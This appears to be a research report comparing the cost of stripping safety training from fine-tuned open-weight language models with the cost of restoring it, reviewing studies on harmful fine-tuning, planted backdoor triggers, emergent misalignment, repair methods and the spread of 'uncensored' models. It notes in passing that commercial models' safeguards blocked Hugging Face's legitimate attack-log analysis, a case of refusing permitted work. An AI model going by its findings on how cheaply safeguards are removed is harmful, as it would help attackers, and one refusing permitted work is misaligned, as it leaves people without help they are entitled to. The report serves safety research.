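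The patch made 100 percent of responses safe after each of the three purely harmful attacks on both models, and at least 94 percent when the attack data also contained ordinary tasks. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 68.3 to 68.0. The patch had to be trained on copies of the model with gradually increasing damage. A patch trained only on the undamaged model reached 16 percent safety in one test, and one trained only on the most damaged copy reached 9 percent.

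Training the patch took 1,245 seconds, and applying it took 0.41 seconds per model. The total therefore follows the same F + nc formula as a shared removal, with n now the number of damaged models. The one-example repair took 15 seconds per model in the same comparison, so TRACE becomes cheaper in computing time after about 86 models:

1,245 ÷ (15.0 − 0.4) ≈ 85

A company that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tuned models would pass that number quickly, but someone with one damaged model would need nearly the whole 1,245 seconds to repair it. If all eight GPUs in Li and colleagues' machine were busy throughout, that is 2.8 GPU-hours, or about $8. Someone whose only model is badly damaged might still prefer to pay that for a repair that works.

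### What a repair brings back

These repairs seem mainly to reactivate safeguards the original developer built in. One refusal about security checks contains no information about poisons or fraud, yet it restores refusals on those subjects too. The repaired models also end up close to where they started. Mistral answered 23.6 percent of the harmful requests originally and 16.4 percent after repair, while Llama went back to zero.

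Zhang, He and colleagues offer an explanation for this. They measured how various refusals would change the weights during training and found that twenty directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the change, depending on the model. Different refusals largely shared these directions. In their work on safety routing, Guo and colleagues found that placing a fixed piece of text before the answer cut the success rate of attacks on a damaged Llama model from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without changing any weights. The model learned nothing from the text, so at least some of the safeguard must have survived the damage.

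GPT-4o's quick recovery from its training on insecure code supports the same conclusion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls this effect emergent re-alignment, but gives inconsistent figures for how many secure-code examples it took. The paper describes 35 training steps with four examples each, or 140 in total, but gives the total as 120, and a summary table lists 200.

Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of responses misaligned after 35 steps. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The unrelated data seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing what the model had learned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps.

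A repair can also make a model refuse more harmful requests than it did before the damage. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs different repair methods on the same damaged models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80 percent of harmful requests on average across seven tests, and 78 percent after fine-tuning on maths. A simple weight edit raised this to 97 percent. The edit drew on a reference model that had received extra safety training, which probably explains part of the gain. Some of the gain could also come from the model refusing requests indiscriminately, including harmless ones, which this average doesn't measure.

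The low reported costs therefore apply to models that originally had reasonable safeguards. They give little idea of what it would cost to make a model safe if its developer had never added safeguards.

### Where repaired models still fail

A repair can work less well when the prompt format changes. Chat software usually wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave these out or write their own. Guo, Ma and colleagues damaged Llama 2's safeguards using its standard chat format, then repaired them in the same format with five methods. Attack success rates on the repaired models were between 2.4 and 30.9 percent in that format and between 19.7 and 42.3 percent in a plain format.

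Guo, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the repairs depend on the prompt. That seems right, but the original Llama 2 had the same weakness, with 1.7 percent in the chat format and 18.6 percent in the plain one. The best repair, at 19.7 percent on plain prompts, roughly restored the original model, including this weakness. The two worst, at 36.4 and 42.3 percent, left some of the damage unrepaired.

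Repair is less effective when the repairer guesses the attacker's format wrongly. With 1,500 examples in the matching format, Guo, Ma and colleagues' method reduced the attack success rate from 62.1 to 2.4 percent. In the wrong format, 1,500 examples reduced it only to 35.6 percent and 6,500 only to 26 percent, so adding more data is a poor substitute for testing several formats.

Refusal tests can also miss the damage that matters most for a model's actual use. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But on prompts designed to make it justify decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion, the share of responses that did so rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. After repair, the model refused 97.5 percent of the general requests, more than the original model did, but still gave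 such justifications in 83.3 percent of its responses to the other prompts.

Hidden triggers are harder to assess. Zhang, He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the request. The model answered 12.4 percent of harmful requests without the trigger and 92.7 percent with it, and their single-example fix reduced both figures to zero. With the trigger present, the share fell from 82.4 to 18.2 percent for Mistral and from 92.7 to 10.6 percent for Qwen. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the trigger and knew what to test. Someone who doesn't know the trigger could apply the same fix but couldn't confirm that it worked.

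A repaired model may break again as easily as before. None of the one-example, quantization and TRACE experiments included an attack on the repaired model. If the repair mostly restores the original safeguards, the model is probably about as fragile as it was at first. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran repeated rounds of damage and repair, which bear on whether the costs of damage and repair are linked. For budgeting, it is safest to assume that every new round of fine-tuning will require another test and perhaps another repair.

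### The cost of the whole job

The table lists the repair runs, with Li and colleagues' safety rates converted to the share of unsafe responses. The studies use different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Repair | Damaged model | Data for the repair | Time | Unsafe responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, He and colleagues, one example | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1 example, chosen from 256 | 0.02 GPU-hours, measured on Llama 2 7B | 95.5% → 0% |
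| The same repair, retested by Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 harmful examples | 1 example | 15 seconds | 89% → 87% |
| RESTA, tested by Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 harmful examples | 5,000 harmful examples | 140 seconds once, then 7 per model | 89% → 92% |
| Li and colleagues, TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 harmful examples | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples | 1,245 seconds once, then 0.41 per model | 89% → 0% |
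| Tan and colleagues, quantization | Llama 2 7B, data one-tenth harmful | 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 | 44.2% → 8.7% |
| Guo, Ma and colleagues, two teachers | Gemma 2 9B, 1,500 harmful examples among ordinary ones | 1,500 examples | 16 minutes, measured on a different task | 63.3% → 5.3% |
| *Persona Features*, secure code | GPT-4o, 6,000 examples of insecure code | 120 to 200 examples | 35 training steps | 0.1% afterwards |

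Finding the example is an additional cost. Zhang, He and colleagues don't report it separately, but trying all 256 candidates one at a time would take about 5 GPU-hours, or $15, not including testing. Their search was presumably more efficient. They have published the example, so others can now use it for free.

Anyone restoring safeguards also has to find the models that need repair, and a fine-tune's purpose doesn't reliably predict how much safety the model lost. In Seth and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on code lowered the average refusal rate by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public fine-tunes from Hugging Face. Among these, seven versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama ranged from 14 points less safe than the original to 6 points safer.

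Han and Takahashi's repair needs no training. They compare the original model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt, derive a "safety direction" from the difference, and add it to the fine-tuned models as a small change to the weights. On the Llama models, this recovered about 55 percent of the average loss across safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability. On the Qwen models, improving safety worsened needless refusals and general ability more sharply. Applying such a patch to every model without testing first would therefore be risky, particularly as Zhang, Li and colleagues made some undamaged Gemma 2 models less safe by applying a repair to them.

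Some damage may not show up in tests. OpenAI's researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, one of which they called the "toxic persona". That feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though their misalignment test still gave a score of zero. Checking a model's internal features could therefore provide an earlier warning, but it takes more skill than running a list of prompts.

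For a group of n fine-tuned models, of which k turn out to need repair, the full cost is roughly:

cost ≈ preparation + n × test + k × (repair + retest)

Testing a repaired model can easily take longer than repairing it. MMLU has 14,079 questions. Assuming 700 tokens per question, including worked examples, running them through an 8-billion-parameter model takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 14,079 × 700 ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 operations, or about five minutes on an H100. That is 20 times as long as the 15-second repair, and MMLU tests only general ability.

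Suppose a company has 100 such models and 30 need repair. Testing all 100 and retesting the 30 after repair takes 130 tests. At five minutes each, the tests take nearly 11 hours and cost about $32. The 30 repairs together take under 8 minutes and cost less than 40 cents.

The cost is still small because it covers only computing. Seth and colleagues' loan model needed tests written specifically for fair lending, and a medical or legal model would need its own. An expert in the field has to write those tests and read at least some of the answers, and a day of that person's time would probably cost more than all the computing in the example.

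## Checking whether the two costs are linked

The cheapest repair needs no training at all. Anyone who still has the developer's original file can delete the damaged copy and load the original again, which costs a download however expensive the removal was. So cheap repair can't strictly imply cheap removal. (Going back to the original also throws away whatever useful skills the fine-tuning added, which is why people bother with the other repairs.)

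The inference might still be a good rule of thumb for current safety training methods. The evidence for and against it comes mainly from a theory about dataset sizes, a study of accidental damage, and an experiment that both realigned and dealigned the same models.

### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that removing alignment should be easier than adding it. They consider a pretrained model that is aligned on one dataset and then trained on a second, much smaller one. If the model then behaves like the pretrained model again, to within a chosen tolerance, they call the second step "inverse alignment". They call a model elastic if some simple procedure can do this with some such small dataset.

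Their explanation treats training as compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so the number of bits it needs per token shows how well it has learned that kind of text. The theorem concerns three datasets: D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data, and D₃ some further data that disturbs the model. Two ratios describe their sizes:

k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is much greater than 1

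l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is much less than 1

If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then as D₃ grows:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as", so the fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens and aligns it on 150 million, so that k is 100,000. Someone then adds 1.5 million tokens of other data, and the model needs a millionth of a bit more per token on pretraining text. If the constant hidden in Θ is 1, it needs a tenth of a bit more per token on alignment text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Size times change comes to the same amount for both datasets:

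15 trillion × 0.000001 = 150 million × 0.1 = 15 million

The theorem gives only this ratio. A tenth of a bit per token may or may not turn a refusal into an answer, so we can't calculate from the ratio how many examples an attacker needs.

The proof also makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that the model learns a single blend of the datasets, weighted by size. It also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, where a few texts are very common and most are rare, with the same shape in all three datasets. Ji and colleagues consider the Pareto assumption their main theoretical limitation. Their assumption that the datasets are statistically independent looks at least as doubtful, because an attacker's harmful answers are close to the opposite of the safety data.

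The paper is also inconsistent about signs. It defines its normalised measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but the text treats a rise as worse. This doesn't affect the factor k, but it makes the direction of the change less certain. The claim that alignment is what gets lost therefore depends more on the experiments than on the proof.

In the first set of experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on three successive portions of a dataset and saved a version after each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. The backward training gave the lower training loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. On safety data, the loss was 0.3 to 17 percent lower. But a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that fewer examples are needed,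 and the earlier versions' answers might simply have been easier to predict.

The second set of experiments is closer to actually removing safety training. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and then the decline levelled off. Ji and colleagues call this rebound. It was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that were pretrained on more text.

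Rebound can happen in either direction, though, not only back towards harmful behaviour. In a test with film reviews, models rebounded whether they were trained on positive reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse. This suggests that further training can easily undo a model's most recent fine-tuning, whatever its content, which would make some realignment easy for the same reason that dealignment is.

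### From joint training to training in sequence

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but attackers and repairers take a finished model and train it only on new data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the argument to successive rounds of fine-tuning, on the grounds that the pretraining data are so much larger that they influence the model's behaviour orders of magnitude more strongly than the fine-tuning data. That may describe what happens correctly, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

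Guo and colleagues' safety-routing experiments show how much the order of training matters. They gave one version of Llama 3.1 extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless ones, and its attack success rate rose from zero to 59.6 percent. If all the data had been mixed in a single run, those 100 examples would have been about 1 percent of the post-training data and would presumably have changed very little. The 10 safety examples that repaired the damage would have been about 0.1 percent. When training happens in sequence, every update comes from the newest data, and the older data affect the result only through the weights the new run starts from.

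The joint-training picture also leaves out a model's history. A model that has never been aligned and one that has lost its alignment could fit the same blend of data equally well, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish aligning a model for the first time from realigning it. That distinction matters a great deal when asking whether easy realignment implies easy dealignment.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, work out a theory for training in sequence. They let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and split the change in S during fine-tuning into a push from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's current state. In the simplest version, where learning about one token doesn't affect any other, the rebound force is:

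rebound = −S × c₊ + (1 − S) × c₋

Here c₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are, and c₋ measures the same for the other answers. For one-token answers, c₊ is 1 if the model always refuses with the same token and 0.1 if it picks evenly among ten. If c₊ and c₋ are both 0.5, a model with S = 0.9 has a rebound of −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40, and one with S = 0.1 has a rebound of +0.40, so the strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are equally easy to push back. If c₊ is 1 instead, and c₋ stays at 0.5, the rebound at S = 0.9 more than doubles, to −0.85.

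The experiments broadly agree. Huang and colleagues took pretrained models with no safety training, taught them either to be safe or to misbehave, and then reversed the training. The models reverted quickly in both cases. Those that had learned to refuse from a fixed template lost their safety faster than those that had learned from varied refusals, even when compared at the same level of safety.

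They then added a third stage, which repeated the training from the first. For a fair comparison, this stage started from models whose behaviour was back at the level of the pretrained model. The longer a model had trained in the first stage, the faster it relearned the behaviour in the third. This was equally true of safety and misbehaviour, so a repaired model could be quicker to start misbehaving again.

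Some effect of the first stage must have survived in the weights. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the original safety data an average log-probability per token of −1.38 before safety training, where numbers closer to zero mean more likely text. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, the average was −1.04, although the model was behaving like the pretrained one again. Huang and colleagues note that a pull towards pretraining can't explain this on its own. In their theory, training can change which refusals a model would give without changing how often it refuses, and a test of behaviour doesn't detect that change. Older mathematical work on forgetting in linear models describes the same effect, in which part of the earlier learning is unaffected by the current task and speeds up relearning.

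They did not measure the forces directly, which would be impractical in a model of this size. Some of the leftover may also be style rather than safety, since a model that has already learned a dataset's tone and layout should relearn them faster. Even so, the leftover is a good reason to treat repair as a different operation from first-time alignment. Elasticity predicts that removal takes less training than the original alignment did, but not that it takes less than repair.

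### Harmless fine-tuning and safety routing

In the safety-routing study, 100 harmless examples were enough to break a model's safety and 10 safety examples were enough to restore it, which makes it tempting to infer that the two costs are linked. Guo and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's release, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. The table gives the attack success rates.

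| Starting model | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100, adapter only | 5,000, all weights | 5,000, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Plus 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Plus about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The jump from 0 to 85.7 percent is the worst case in the table. Training only an adapter did far less damage with 100 examples, but much of that protection was gone with 5,000 examples.

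The repairs used 10 safety examples after the short runs and 50 after the long ones, and they restored little besides refusals. Training all the weights of the 256-example version on 5,000 harmless examples had cut its MMLU score from 66.5 to 30.6 percent, and the score was still only 32.7 percent after the repair. Refusals were easy to restore because most of what they depend on had survived the training, unlike the lost general ability.

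Guo and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the models, first by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. A single direction of change accounted for 49 percent of that sensitivity, compared with 27 percent for answers to science questions. Refusals that depend on so few directions are easy to disable by accident. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the last layer had grown 11.2 times, while that of the science answers had grown 1.2 times.

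They also checked which words each layer favoured as the model began its answer. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying started earlier and became stronger. Then they copied internal states from the undamaged model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing.

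That last figure confirms only that the decision has changed by the end of the calculation, not that the damage happened in the last layer. A model converts its last layer's state almost directly into the next word, so copying over the undamaged model's state practically guarantees the undamaged model's choice.

A larger study by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, supports this. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. For each original model, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's internal activity. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

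Of the 138 versions, 84 had become at least 10 percentage points more willing to answer harmful requests. In all 84, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the last token of the request, even in a Ministral model that answered 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. But a few tokens later, just before the model starts its answer, these versions kept a median of only 38 percent of the original separation between the two kinds of request, compared with 87 percent for the others. The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

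In five of the eight models, this change was visible halfway through the layers, so Guo and colleagues' focus on the end of the network is probably too narrow. But there is good evidence for their broader point that harmless fine-tuning mostly leaves a model able to recognise a harmful request and weakens the link between recognising it and refusing.

This evidence has two limits. A probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether anyone can use it to restore refusals. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test, which drew harmful and harmless requests from different collections. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even on the original models, and the less safe versions kept a median of 84 percent of the separation measured at the end of the request.

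Both studies also concern accidental damage to the safeguards, and someone trying to remove them may do deeper damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues examined the layers of Gemma 2 as it processed one unsafe question after several deliberate attacks. After a weak attack, words of apology still appeared in the later layers. After the most effective attack, harmful words had replaced them from layer 30 onwards. One question on one model is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a repair that works after an accident will also work after an attack.

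### Training the same models in both directions

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* is the most direct test of the inference, because the same team removed and restored safeguards with the same set of methods. Zhang, Li and colleagues used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2) and six common fine-tuning methods. They tested each model with 1,900 unsafe questions. Three other models voted on whether the answers were unsafe, and the votes matched human labels 84 percent of the time.

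Before any attack, Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of the questions, GLM-4 to 25 percent, Llama to 35 percent and Mistral to 53 percent. The most effective attack raised the average from 29 to 75 percent and lowered utility by about 1 point. Gemma 2 resisted the five other methods well, with at most 23 percent unsafe answers, but the most effective one raised its rate to 80 percent. Since an attacker can choose the method, resistance to the other five gives limited protection.

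For removal, the researchers varied the number of examples from 13 (one for each category of harm) to 390. With one method, 13 examples were enough to badly damage every model except Gemma 2, and the effect levelled off at about 65 examples.

For repair they used two public datasets, with 950 examples from safe-rlhf and 500 from hh-rlhf. (A sentence in the paper gives both numbers for hh-rlhf, but its table of datasets shows which number belongs to which.) They tried the repairs only on Llama and Gemma 2. The larger set worked much better. In one test on Llama, the smaller set reduced unsafe answers only from 74 to 63 percent.

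The researchers looked for a small dataset only for removal, so their figures of 950 examples for repair and 13 for removal don't show that repair needs 73 times as much data. They built the repair sets from 50 examples in each of 19 or 10 categories, so that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker did would cover most kinds of harm, and they never tried smaller sets. Other teams have repaired the same Llama model with ten examples or even one.

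The two kinds of data also differ in quality. The attack examples pair a clearly unsafe answer with a clear refusal, while the public repair data often show only that one answer is less harmful than another. When the researchers reversed their own 390 attack examples, so that the refusals became the preferred answers, they got the best repair of the three. This is the closest the study comes to a fair comparison, because it uses the same data in both directions, and the attacker's advantage looks much smaller there.

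Repair reduced utility more than the attacks did. The worst attack method lowered the average score on four ordinary tests from 74.7 to 68.5, while the worst repair lowered Llama's score from 77.5 to 55.8. Part of that drop is probably due to answer format. After one of the attacks, about a fifth of Llama's answers on a reading test were not in the required form, and Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that the same weakness explains the bad repair. Gemma 2's utility barely changed. The repair method that restored the most safety also lowered Llama's utility the most on average, so a defender may face a tradeoff between safety and utility that the attacker doesn't.

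Finally, they attacked and repaired Llama five times in a row. Utility declined modestly. Each attack tended to leave the model slightly less unsafe than the previous attack had, and each repair tended to leave it slightly less safe than the previous repair had, so the safety levels after attack and after repair moved closer together. The same happened when they used the same 390 examples in both directions. If attack and repair were exact opposites, the model would have returned to the same two states each time.

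This is slightly at odds with Huang and colleagues' finding that models are faster to relearn what they were previously taught. But the two teams measured different things: one timed how quickly a model changed, and the other recorded where it ended up after a full run. A model could well change faster but stop changing sooner. Nobody has measured both over several rounds, so it isn't clear whether repeated repairs get faster or just less effective.

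The repaired model also differs from the original in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, one of them gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With an added instruction that resembled the insecure-code data, it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. Repair can therefore appear to need little training because the test misses misalignment that remains.

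### A common cause

The three main studies appear to disagree about whether alignment is easier to add or remove, mostly because they compared different things. Ji and colleagues found removal easier than alignment, but they compared it with first-time alignment, not repair. Guo and colleagues repaired a model with a tenth of the examples that had broken it. However, the 100 examples that broke the model in their safety-routing study were harmless, and someone trying to remove the safeguards would need fewer. Zhang, Li and colleagues used far more data for repair than for removal, but their 950 repair examples were never meant to be a minimum.

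Removing a safeguard and restoring it seem to take about the same effort when both use small datasets aimed at the safeguard. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on ten examples made it comply with 99.8 percent of harmful requests. It also shows sample answers in which ten safety examples had restored the model's refusals. Sample answers are weaker evidence than a success rate, but the use of ten examples in each direction fits the general pattern.

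The most likely explanation is that both costs are low for the same reason. The usual safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, relies on an ability to recognise harm that the model mostly had already, and changes how that recognition affects the answer. Removal is cheap because the attacker only has to disrupt that last effect and doesn't have to teach the model anything. Repair is cheap because the repairer can build on the recognition, which is still there, and, if Huang and colleagues are right, on a trace of the developer's original training.

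A common cause makes one cost evidence about the other without making it a guarantee. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a model's safeguard is of this shallow kind. Suppose also that repair is cheap for 95 percent of shallow safeguards and for 60 percent of deeper ones, since even a deep safeguard may be easy to mend after slight damage. Learning that repair is cheap then raises the 70 percent to:

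(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 79 percent

The inputs are invented, but the small rise doesn't depend on their exact values. If realignment is usually cheap whether or not a model's safeguards are easy to remove, then cheap realignment is weak evidence about those safeguards.

The link also does not hold when its cause is absent. With data filtering, removing the safeguards may be difficult, but teaching the model to refuse could still take only a few examples. Safeguards can also be easy to remove and difficult to repair, as when the one-example repair failed on models that had trained on 1,000 harmful examples.

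None of these studies was designed to test whether models whose safety is harder to remove are also harder to repair. The safety-routing experiments allow a small comparison, in which the model that was harder to break was, if anything, easier to repair. The Llama model trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples lost less of its safety after training on 100 harmless examples than the model with 256 did, yet ten safety examples repaired both. Putting a short refusal at the start of each answer cut attack success to 2.1 percent in the model with about 10,000 examples but left it at 34.9 percent in the model with 256.

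This is one comparison on one small model, where the damage was accidental and nobody tried to shrink the repair sets. It does suggest that more safety training can make a safeguard harder to remove but easier to restore, because more of it remains to be reactivated. If a developer reports only that repair has become easier, readers can't tell whether the safeguard is better or just shallow.

For an ordinary chat model whose only safeguard is refusal, cheap repair and cheap removal usually go together, so an evaluator who finds one can reasonably expect the other. For a model with any other kind of safeguard, finding one is almost no evidence of the other. Evaluators rarely need this inference, because measuring the removal cost directly takes less than $20 of computing for an 8-billion-parameter model at 2024 prices.

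## Working out which copies a repair can reach

Even if removing and restoring safeguards cost the same, someone who wants a model without safeguards would need only one altered copy, whereas getting everyone to use a safe model would mean repairing copies held by people who may not want the repair.

| Holder | Wants the repair? | Can apply it? | Can others make them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually | Yes, to its own files and later releases | Yes, but only for those files |
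| Company offering the model as a service | Usually, unless it sells the lack of safeguards | Yes, and one repair covers all its users | Yes, through customers, payment firms or the law |
| Business that has fine-tuned the model | Usually, once it knows about the damage | Yes, with some technical help | Partly, since outsiders rarely see the model |
| Hosting platform | It varies | It can remove or restrict a file more easily than repair it | Partly, through public pressure or the law |
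| Person seeking harmful use | No | Yes, but has no reason to | Hardly ever |

### What each holder can do

A developer can lose control of a model within hours of releasing it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. They said in a post, which Android Authority reproduced, that they had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft could have repaired its own file for a few dollars, but this would not have changed those copies.

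A company that offers a model as a service can reach all its customers with one repair, because they all use the copy on its servers. But some companies want a model that doesn't refuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) describes how Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2 percent of the time. Venice.ai could easily afford a repair, but restoring the refusals would remove the feature it commissioned.

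Businesses, too, can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. It instead used the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.2, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports. A security team in that position might well reject a repair that made its model more cautious.

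A hosting platform could in principle retrain an uploaded model to refuse harmful requests again. But the platform would then be distributing its own version under someone else's name, and the uploader could post the old one elsewhere. People who want to use the model for harm are the hardest to reach, since they can run it offline on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask it.

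### Who makes the last change

By contrast, some providers do the fine-tuning on their own servers. The customer supplies the data, but the provider trains the model and decides whether anyone can use it. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older guide that covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes an additional check of the customer's data before training starts. Microsoft says customers of its serverless service can't download the fine-tuned model.

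Both guides leave the customer to fix a model that fails. The provider could instead repair the model before releasing it, and the one-example repair of GPT-4.1 suggests that this would be cheap.

The developer can repair a model before releasing its weights, but anyone who downloads them can change the model afterwards and use it in whatever state they like. If the developer later publishes a better repair, the holder can ignore it, and making repairs cheaper doesn't change the fact that the holder acts last.

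A reasonable objection is that providers' checks also fail. Stanford HAI (2024) argued that when customers can fine-tune a closed model, its risk is much closer to an open model's than the policy debate assumed. Qi and colleagues' 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this, and attackers have since found less obvious methods. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) note that some datasets are only implicitly harmful and may escape detection. They built an AI agent that examines the data, compares the model before and after training, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score.

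A provider may indeed let a dealigned model through, but it still has the weights, so it can run a better test later and then repair the model or switch it off. It can't do that to a copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so this kind of control may matter less in future, at least for OpenAI's models.

### A thousand copies and a one-dollar repair

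Suppose 1,000 people each have a copy of the same model, harmless fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards on every copy, and a repair costs $1. All but one of them apply it. The last person likes the model as it is and publishes the unrepaired copy, and 500 new people download it before the hosting platform takes it down. The table leaves out the platform's own copy.

| Stage | Repaired copies | Copies without working safeguards | Spent on repair |
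|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | $0 |
| 999 holders apply the repair | 999 | 1 | $999 |
| The last holder publishes the model and 500 people download it | 999 | 501 | $999 |
| The platform removes the published copy | 999 | 501 | $999 |

Whether the $999 was well spent depends on where the harm would have come from. The repair prevented nearly all of it if well-meaning people were going to get dangerous answers by accident, but none of it if the harm was going to come from the one person who wanted a model without safeguards. After publication, a third of the 1,500 copies have no working safeguards, and many of the people who have those copies probably went looking for a model without them. Making the repair free would save $999 and change nothing else in the table.

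One uncooperative holder in a thousand may sound pessimistic, but popular models have far more than a thousand holders. If each of n holders has a probability p of publishing an altered copy, and they decide independently, then:

probability that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 holders and a p of 1 in 1,000, this probability is 63 percent. For a million holders and a p of 1 in 100,000, it is above 99.99 percent. Holders don't really decide independently, but for a widely used model it is safest to assume that somebody will publish an altered copy.

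### Altered models in circulation

Many people have already removed the safeguards from open-weight models. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published by the news site Transformer in November, reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the model's safeguards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024.

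Garcia and colleagues searched more widely and found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies of them, which are easier to run at home. The rest were merged models and datasets. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the repositories and didn't check its accuracy against human judgments.

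*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models by tracing links between models and the datasets used to train them. The most downloaded is the original Mistral 7B, with nearly 20 million downloads. Its developer released it without moderation, so those downloads are poor evidence of demand for altered models. The counts also overlap and use different definitions, so adding them together would be a mistake.

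A tag is only the uploader's description and doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Lin and colleagues gave 84 of the uncensored models 55 harmful requests, and the models answered 69 percent on average. They also tested 22 models with safeguards, which answered 23 percent. The uncensored models answered 89 percent of the requests about malware but 40 percent of those about adult content. A reply counted as an answer if it contained no stock refusal phrase, as in Gade and colleagues' AdvBench test.

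Capability also matters, because an attacker generally gains less from a small model than from a large one. About 41 percent of the entries in Garcia and colleagues' count are models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A tag on GLM-5.3 is more worrying. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found this model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

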